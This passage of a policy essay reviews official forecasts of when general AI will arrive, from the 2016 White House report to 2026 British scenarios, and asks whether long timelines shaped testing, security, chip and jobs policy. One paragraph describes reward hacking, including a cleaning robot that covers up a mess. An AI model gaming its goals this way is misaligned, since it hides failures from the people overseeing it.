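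The officials were more confident about the near future. They called it "almost certain" that leading models would become more capable over the next few years if developers kept their access to data, computing power, money and skills. On the scale US intelligence analysts use, that phrase means a probability of 95–99%. A forecast at the midpoint, 97%, gets a Brier score of 0.0009 if it comes true. But that score doesn't show much skill, because hardly anyone in 2023 expected AI to stop improving. The officials also listed improvements that some experts expected, such as handling several kinds of data, solving harder mathematics and working in less common languages, and all of these have happened.

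The paper calls numerical forecasts a "limited tool" that depends on assumptions and often on a small pool of experts. Judgments in words have the same weaknesses, and people can at least check a number later. More usefully, the paper lists four things that could make the current approach falter: a shortage of computing power, diminishing returns to larger models, a lack of good training data, and slow adoption. Officials can watch for these without first agreeing on a date for general AI. By December 2026, none had stopped progress.

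They also argued that a focus on AGI "may not be productive", because a model's dangers come from particular abilities. This is a good argument about hacking or biological weapons, but it is weaker for jobs. Generality matters a great deal there, because workers whose occupation disappears can retrain for another only if machines can't do that one too.

Outside experts, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, reviewed a companion paper for the UK Government (2023). In that paper, the government acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated. Officials said that neither paper represented government policy, so ministers could publish the evidence without committing to a forecast.

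### An international report that kept falling behind

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, which Bengio chaired. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated experts to advise him. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2024), appeared that May. Its contributors disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Some thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely".

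Two and a half years later, the experts who expected a slowdown look wrong so far. The interim report doesn't look wrong, because it accurately described the experts' disagreement without taking a side.

The full report, published in January 2025, again recorded that some experts expected slow progress, others rapid and others extremely rapid. After the writing was finished in early December, but before publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were so much better than earlier ones that Bengio added a note about them. In October 2025, the team began issuing updates between the annual editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not keep up with the field.

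The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts worked on, was published in February 2026. It says that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically", for instance if AI began to speed up AI research. It also includes forecasts prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought some numbers back into official work.

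The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the scenarios in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026). It judged four possibilities plausible: AI progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate. If progress stalled, AI in 2030 would be at roughly the level of early 2026. That scenario is already nearly ruled out, because AI has since moved well past that level in mathematics and in learning unfamiliar games. Progress could still stop now, but at a higher level than the OECD described.

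### A race and a committee in Washington

American bodies gave even less detail about timing. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan group that advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. The commissioners described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a higher bar than the White House set in 2016. Their recommendation gave no date or probability.

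The commissioners' call for a race is better evidence of how much they feared losing to China than of when they expected general AI. It suggests they thought someone might win fairly soon, but governments have paid for research on fusion power since the 1950s without expecting it quickly.

A year later, Congress used the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 to order the Pentagon to set up the AI futures committee. Its members must study how advanced AI could develop over several time horizons, including towards AGI, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Their report could be the closest thing yet to an official American follow-up to the 2016 forecast. The act did not define AGI, so the committee will have to write its own definition for anyone to be able to check its conclusions.

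### Britain's scenarios for 2030

The most detailed recent official assessment is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026. It replaces the scenarios in the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which officials drew up in 2023 but did not publish in full until April 2025. They warned that parts of the earlier report "may also soon become dated", and some have. Officials have replaced the scenario "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn", because they now think AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively.

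The new scenarios follow three paths for AI's abilities, and officials declined to say how likely each was. They also defined AGI loosely in the glossary, as human-level performance at "most cognitive tasks", and more strictly in an annex, as human-level performance at any cognitive task a person can do.

| Path to 2030 | What AI can do | General AI by the glossary? | General AI by the White House definition? |
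|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | No | No |
| Progress continues | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Yes | Probably not |
| Progress takes off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes | Yes, or very nearly |

By the glossary's definition, then, general AI arrives by 2030 if progress merely continues. The officials did not point this out, but they wrote in the annex that AGI could come before 2030 if current methods keep improving, or significantly later if AI needs a fundamentally new approach.

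In the fastest scenario, AI overtakes experts from 2029 onwards, almost the same date as the earliest one in the White House's footnote 14. The council mentioned this possibility in 2016 and set it aside, but British departments were later meant to test their plans against it.

The assessment's slow scenario, meant to describe the slowest plausible progress to 2030, was probably already too slow for mathematics in 2026. In that scenario, the AI of 2030 is still "limited at producing novel insights" and can't drive scientific breakthroughs on its own. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three months after the assessment's publication. The scenario could still hold in biology or engineering, where answers are harder to check.

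The officials' own figures also suggest faster progress than their middle path. They quoted METR's estimates that leading models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a person 4 minutes as of March 2024, and tasks that would take a person 12 hours as of February 2026. This is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. Yet in the annex they put the doubling time at about seven months, which would have raised the task length from 4 minutes to only about 40 minutes over the same period.

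Even at the slower rate, models would be able to do tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, by the middle of 2028. In the middle path, AI completes tasks that could take a month or longer by 2030. The officials had some reason for caution, since METR's figures cover software and require only a 50% success rate, while most jobs are messier and less tolerant of failure. But the middle path might require progress to slow down, so "continues" is not a very accurate name for it.

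### Honest ranges and missing probabilities

The table sets out how the form of official statements changed.

| Date | Official statement on general AI | Form | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | White House: very unlikely within 20 years | Single judgment | Yes, by October 2036 |
| January 2017 | JASON: no sign of a revolution in AGI | Description of the field | No, except its view of deep learning |
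| September 2021 | UK strategy: a serious long-term risk | Risk without a date | No |
| October 2023 | UK paper: 2025 to 2070 to never | Range of expert opinion | No |
| May 2024 | Interim international report: experts disagree on the pace | Statement of disagreement | No |
| November 2024 | US–China commission: race to build it | Recommendation | No |
| December 2025 | US defense act: study it and report | Monitoring | Not yet |
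| February 2026 | International report: progress may slow, continue or accelerate | Scenarios and regular updates | Hardly |
| June 2026 | UK scenarios: three paths to 2030 | Scenarios | Only in part |

The newer statements describe expert opinion more accurately than the White House did when it claimed a consensus. It is much harder to tell whether they predict AI more accurately. A set of scenarios that ranges from a slowdown to a take-off covers almost every outcome, even if the person who wrote it knew nothing about AI.

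Probabilities would fix this. Suppose British officials had given the middle path a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for all three paths, so lower is better. The officials would score 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or about 0.38, if the middle path came true, and 0.88 if either of the others did. Someone with no opinion, who gave each path a one-in-three chance, would score 0.67 in every case. In 2031, a reader could then see whether the officials had done better than that.

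The Government Office for Science reasonably avoids calling any scenario the most likely. It wants departments to test their plans against all the scenarios, and many would prepare only for the one it singled out. Officials also said that calculating probabilities cannot resolve the kind of uncertainty surrounding AI's future.

But departments need at least a rough probability to decide whether to pay for a precaution, and officials who aren't given one have to guess. If spending £1 billion now would prevent a £20 billion loss in a take-off, and would be wasted otherwise, it is worth doing only if the chance of a take-off is above 5%.

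When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it treated highly capable AI as a baseline and left out both scenarios in which progress slows. Its staff reasoned that the important question for health care was how Britain would use advanced AI, "not whether advanced AI will exist". They may be right, but the original scenarios had no probabilities attached, and the department's version is close to a forecast.

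The document also still contains some firm predictions. Officials called the scenarios "not predictions", but then wrote that AI's capabilities "will continue to increase" and that they expected AI to become the main source of Britain's productivity growth. Economists will eventually be able to check the productivity claim, which is bolder than it looks, given how little the economy has grown since 2017.

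### Felten and Holdren

Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the White House subcommittee, described himself as a "Singularity skeptic" on the blog *Freedom to Tinker* in January 2018, after returning to Princeton. The singularity is a hypothetical moment when AI starts improving itself so quickly that human life changes beyond recognition. Felten argued that a machine could improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion. For example, if each round of improvement brought half the gain of the one before, the total gain could never exceed twice the first.

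This argument is about what happens once machines are good at AI research, so Felten could have held it while giving up the 20-year forecast. In 2024 he was a senior adviser to the interim international report, as were Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich, who had both briefed JASON in 2016. The contributors stated that the text did not represent any individual's views, so it can't show that any of the three changed their minds. It does show that official assessments became less confident while still drawing on some of the same experts.

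John Holdren's clearest statements on the subject are still the two letters from 2016. He later returned to Harvard and to his older interests in energy and climate. He has made no well-known revision to the forecast, but that is weak evidence that he still believes it, since few former officials revisit one sentence in an old letter.

### Pesenti and Hall

Jérôme Pesenti expressed more scepticism after the review than he had in it. He became Facebook's head of AI in 2018, and in December 2019 he told *Wired* that the field was still very far from matching human intelligence. He also thought progress would soon "hit the wall" because costs were rising too fast. He said an experiment might cost seven figures, but nobody could afford nine or ten. In May 2020, about two weeks before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, he wrote on Twitter that there was "no such thing as AGI".

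Pesenti's forecast about costs has failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, a nine-figure sum. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Pesenti was right that costs would rise steeply, but he seems to have underestimated how much companies would pay. He expected cost to slow progress, so the mistake also undermines one of his main reasons for thinking general AI was far away.

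Wendy Hall's later work suggests that she favours closer monitoring of AI. Hall served on the AI Council, which advised the government on the 2021 strategy, and then on the UN's advisory body on AI. In September 2024 that body called for an international scientific panel to report on AI every year, and the General Assembly created one in August 2025. Monitoring was a new concern, as the recommendations in Hall and Pesenti's review had been about skills, data, research and adoption. We can't infer from this when Hall expects general AI, because someone could want annual reports whether they thought it was near or decades away.

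### The US commissioners

The people whose views changed most were US commissioners. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, sat on the commission when its draft put breakthroughs decades away. In March 2023 he and 13 colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of GPT-4. They wrote that the model could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, though they did not think it matched people at everything. The commission's claim therefore still holds if it referred to general AI in the White House sense. If it referred to *more* general AI, Horvitz had in effect declared it wrong 26 months after the draft. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, GPT-4's developer, so Microsoft's researchers had an interest in judging the model generously.

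Other commissioners have left less evidence of their later views. Andy Jassy became Amazon's chief executive in 2021, and by 2023 the company had a team named after AGI, but a firm can pursue a goal without expecting to reach it soon. Robert Work joined the board of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt created at Henry Kissinger's suggestion (AI Today, 2025). Much of the commission's staff continued their work there. By 2024 former commission staff were writing about how AGI would arrive, though a board member need not share the staff's views on timing.

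Schmidt has given the shortest timeline, though he distanced himself from it somewhat. At one of the project's events in April 2025, he said that AGI would come within three to five years. He called this the "San Francisco consensus", joking that everyone who believed it lived there. A month earlier, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, he and two co-authors had argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI, partly because rivals might sabotage it. He was more cautious about timing in August 2025, when he and Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* that "it is uncertain how soon artificial general intelligence can be achieved". They urged Silicon Valley to pay more attention to uses of the AI it already had.

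These statements show that Schmidt no longer thinks it safe to assume that general AI is decades away. They don't show that the shorter timeline is right, and he may have been reporting other people's confidence more than his own. The three-to-five-year window from April 2025 ends in April 2030, more than six years before the White House forecast comes due. If general AI arrived in 2035, the "San Francisco consensus" would have been too early, and the forecast in the report of the commission he chaired would have been too late.

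## Whether the long timelines affected policy

A wrong forecast matters only if a better one would have led people to act differently. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The council thought the best way to prepare was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities.

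If the council was right, its 20-year forecast was harmless even if general AI arrives well before 2036.

### The case for the same policies either way

Much of what the council recommended was worth doing on any timeline. White House economists had calculated that doubling or tripling research spending in every field would benefit the country, because companies underinvest in basic research whose gains go mostly to others. Officials who understand machine learning can regulate driverless cars now and recognise a more dangerous system later. Monitoring AI progress is useful however far off general AI is, and most useful when the government doesn't know how long it will take.

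The public comments support the council on safety research, since Nick Bostrom and a company hoping to sell robots asked for much the same work. Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread the fears, proposed four research topics to the White House. One was reward hacking, in which a system achieves its goal literally but not in the way its designers intended. Alex Kozak of X, Google's experimental laboratory, listed the same problem among those that mattered for ordinary products, and gave the example of a cleaning robot that covers up a mess. Both comments are in MIRI's collection.

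Early action could also have targeted the wrong kind of AI. The most impressive systems of 2016 played games, and a law written for their successors might not have covered language models at all.

### Policies that depend on timing

The council presented its policies for the "near-to-medium term" as right whether or not the fears about general AI were justified, but that was plausible only if general AI was distant. The next ten years are too early for most special preparations if general AI is forty years away, but they are the only time to make them if it is ten years away.

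Governments that expect general AI at different dates could fund quite different AI research. The council counted "faster progress on AI" among the benefits of more money, but to someone who thinks the fears are justified, faster progress also means less time to make AI safe. Andrew Critch of MIRI told the White House that machine-learning researchers often built something and saw what happened, and that this would be the wrong way to develop superintelligent machines. He wanted researchers to start work at once on a theory of how such machines would behave.

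Four other policies depend more heavily on timing:

- **Public capacity to test advanced AI.** A government needs years to recruit specialists and develop tests, so it has to begin well before the systems it is worried about exist.
- **Security at AI companies.** A thief who copies a trained model's parameters gets the results of the training without paying for it. Better security can't undo a theft that has already happened.
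- **Chip export controls.** Controls slow a rival down until it can make its own chips, and they give it a reason to learn how. They are therefore most attractive to a government that expects the decisive years to come soon. One that expects general AI in 2060 might prefer to keep its rival dependent on imports.
- **Preparation for job losses.** Retraining helps if AI takes over some occupations slowly. If it takes over most of them within a few years, people will need income more than courses.

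The United States and Britain began them at the following times.

| Policy | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced AI | AI Safety Institute announced, November 2023 | £100 million taskforce, April 2023; AI Safety Institute, November 2023 |
| Security at AI companies | Voluntary promises by seven companies, July 2023 | Guidelines issued jointly with the US, November 2023 |
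| Chip export controls | Broad controls on sales to China, October 2022 | Controls on some advanced chip technology, April 2024 |
| Preparing for job losses | Plan for a federal research hub on AI and work, July 2025 | First £64 million for a retraining scheme, November 2017 |

These are starting dates for national programmes, and smaller steps came before some of them. In 2015, for example, the US government stopped Intel from selling advanced chips to four Chinese supercomputing centres. Some of the programmes are still developing. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes an American executive order that sets up classified government assessments of what AI models can do in cyberspace.

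The table shows that when OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, neither government had a body to test it. A small nonprofit group that later became METR did some of the early safety testing. The gap did no obvious lasting damage. A laboratory founded in 2017 would have had little to test before GPT-3 came out in 2020, but it could have been useful between then and 2023.

### Would a better forecast have changed the decision?

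Suppose officials in 2016 were considering a testing laboratory that would cost $50 million a year and take three years to become useful. A laboratory started in 2017 would be ready in 2020, and one started in 2023 would be ready in 2026. Starting early would add six years of funding, or $300 million. For simplicity, assume the early start is useful only if general AI arrives between 2020 and 2026.

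If the White House's working figure of 10% is spread evenly over twenty years, the chance of general AI arriving in those six years is 3%. The 41% implied by Müller and Bostrom's whole sample, spread the same way, gives about 12%. Starting the laboratory early is worthwhile if the laboratory would prevent more than $10 billion of harm under the first forecast ($300 million divided by 0.03), or about $2.4 billion under the second.

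The choice of forecast therefore changes the decision only if the harm is between $2.4 billion and $10 billion. Under either forecast, officials should wait if the harm is smaller and start early if it is larger. Human extinction, the worst outcome the council discussed, would be a harm far greater than $10 billion. Even if most of the 10% chance fell in the 2030s, leaving only 0.3% for the six years, the threshold for starting early would be $100 billion.

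These costs are invented, and the laboratory might not have prevented anything. Still, the calculation suggests that the council could have justified cheap preparations without a shorter timeline, by treating a 10% chance of disaster as a reason to act.

### What happened to the recommendations

The British review got the quickest response. In April 2018, six months after Hall and Pesenti reported, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* offered up to £950 million, with £603 million newly allocated and the rest from existing budgets. Ministers also promised an AI Council of outside experts, an Office for AI to support it, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The council's members took up their posts in 2019. Ministers let the council lapse in 2023, the year they set up the taskforce on advanced AI.

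General AI had little to do with these policies. Hall, Pesenti and two ministers signed a foreword warning that other countries would seize the advantage if Britain waited. The retraining money, which was for digital and construction skills, was also consistent with an expectation of gradual change. AI has since become very good at much of the digital work but is still poor at physical tasks such as bricklaying.

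In the United States, the council's advice on research (Recommendation 13) fared reasonably well. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. President Trump ordered agencies to give AI research priority in 2019, and by the early 2020s civilian agencies alone were spending more than the 2015 total. Agencies changed what they counted as AI, so it is hard to say exactly how much spending grew.

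Other recommendations took longer. The council wanted agencies to take extra care when they used AI to make important decisions about individuals (Recommendation 16), but the White House budget office did not issue binding rules until March 2024. The council also wanted a single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons (Recommendation 23). The Pentagon revised its directive in January 2023, but that applies only to the Pentagon.

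The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence planned for speed. It issued proposals throughout its term and drafted legislation and executive orders for others to adopt. Leishman (2021), in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*, gives the commission's own count of more than 19 recommendations in the defense act for fiscal year 2021. In the transcript of the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), James Langevin, a subcommittee chairman, counted 13 provisions, but he included only those based on the commission's first-quarter proposals. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) reported that the commission's ideas were in more than 190 laws that year, which can't be right, because Congress enacted fewer than 100 laws in 2021.

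The same defense act contained the National AI Initiative Act, which DLT's *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2021) valued at nearly $6.5 billion over five years. The initiative act led to a new White House office, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development* (2021) dates to 12 January 2021. It also required federal standards officials to write a framework for managing AI risks, which they published two years later. The advocacy group With Honor counted seven more of the commission's priorities in the following year's defense act.

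In March 2021, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, set out the commission's main remaining requests.

| Request | What followed |
|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by 2026 | Spending stayed in the low billions |
| Three times as many national AI research institutes | From seven in early 2021 to 25 in 2023 |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies | US controls in October 2022; Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 |
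| Money for American chip factories | A law worth about $53 billion, August 2022 |
| A Digital Service Academy to train government technologists | Congress has not created one |
| A Technology Competitiveness Council led by the vice president | No president has created one |

The $32 billion request was extremely ambitious, since it meant doubling a $2 billion budget every year for four years. In May 2024, after the commission had ended, a group of senators asked for the same amount. *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a commentary on their plan, suggests that they simply took the figure from the commission and listed things to spend it on.

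The commission did well by the usual standard for such bodies. According to FDD (2025), a think tank, governments fully adopt about 31% of a commission's recommendations when no crisis prompted it, and about half when one did. For a cybersecurity commission created by the same 2019 defense act, 58% of its 82 initial recommendations were at least partly implemented within two years. We can't calculate a comparable percentage for the AI commission, because many of its enacted proposals came before its final report, which made over 100. But it started fast, with about 19 proposals included in one act before the final report was published.

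### Haste without a short timeline

The commissioners urged quick action even though they thought general AI was far off. In the January 2021 draft, which Inside Cybersecurity posted, they wrote "Now we must act" four pages before calling breakthroughs in general AI "decades away".

The fears about China, cyberattacks, propaganda and an unprepared military could all come true with narrow AI, so a government can believe that general AI is far off and still act quickly.

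The long timelines may have affected what the commissioners treated as urgent. Most of their requests were for more AI, more chips and more people who could use them. They asked for better testing mainly so that soldiers and officials could trust the government's AI systems. They didn't ask for a public laboratory to check whether companies' most advanced models were becoming dangerous. Someone who expected general AI by 2030 would probably have made one a high priority. Critics quoted by The Batch also feared that promoting military AI would start an arms race, a danger that would be more serious if very powerful AI were close.

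### Other reasons for slow action

Recommendation 16 was meant to protect people from faulty decisions by existing systems, so its value did not depend on general AI, yet the rules took more than seven years. If governments were slow to adopt even policies that made sense on every timeline, obstacles other than long timelines must have been enough to cause long delays.

Changes of administration were one influence on policy. The White House published its report less than a month before an election that the president's party lost, so the follow-up fell to officials who had not written it. The US commission reported six weeks after another change of president. The Heritage Foundation expected that transition to leave the Pentagon with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly holds spending at the previous year's level and blocks new programmes.

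Lack of funding caused delays even when Congress agreed. The defense act for fiscal year 2021 authorised support for chip research and manufacturing but did not pay for it. *Eric Schmidt Warns Congress*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, recounts that fifteen senators wrote to the Biden administration asking for help securing the funds. The money came in August 2022, 19 months after the act became law.

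Agencies resisted too. The commission wanted the Pentagon's AI centre to report directly to the department's leaders. Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Pushes New Programs to Recruit Tech-Savvy Talent into DOD* (2020) reported that Congress decided to require this change because the Pentagon had ignored earlier advice to make it, and that the White House threatened a veto. The dispute was about reporting lines and did not involve anyone's view of general AI.

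It is harder to tell whether the forecast affected industry opposition. In 2016 Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce told the White House that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding, because AI operates within limits that people set. Someone who believes that would oppose precautions however soon they expected general AI. But a company that simply dislikes regulation can cite a long official timeline as a reason to delay it, so the White House forecast could have strengthened existing opposition.

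### Evidence that the forecast itself mattered

The best evidence that long timelines affected policy would be a memo or email in which an official rejected a proposal because they thought general AI was decades away. No such document is public. A policy that changed soon after officials changed their forecast, while everything else stayed the same, would also be evidence.

The closest thing to direct evidence is Obama's interview with *Wired*, in which he connected his priorities to his view that general AI was distant. He said that he had directed his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He thought it prudent to watch for signs of general AI, but expected "our kids, or our grandkids" to see it coming and work out what to do. This is still weak evidence that the forecast affected policy, because nearer threats, such as the Russian hackers who had broken into the Democratic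 Party's computers that year, would probably have come first anyway.

In 2023, AI researchers' forecasts shortened sharply and both governments set up testing bodies, which looks like stronger evidence that timelines affected policy. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just come out, and ministers may have reacted to what officials could see the models do rather than to any forecast date. The British government evidently didn't need an agreed timeline to act, since it launched its institute a month after its officials had declined to take a side on when general AI would arrive.

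A change of forecast doesn't explain the chip controls well either. The United States imposed them almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release and justified them by citing China's use of advanced computing for military and surveillance purposes.

Obama's presidential records have been open to freedom of information requests since January 2022. Drafts and emails from the summer of 2016 could show whether anyone proposed a testing laboratory or tighter security at AI companies, and what reason was given if any such proposal was rejected.
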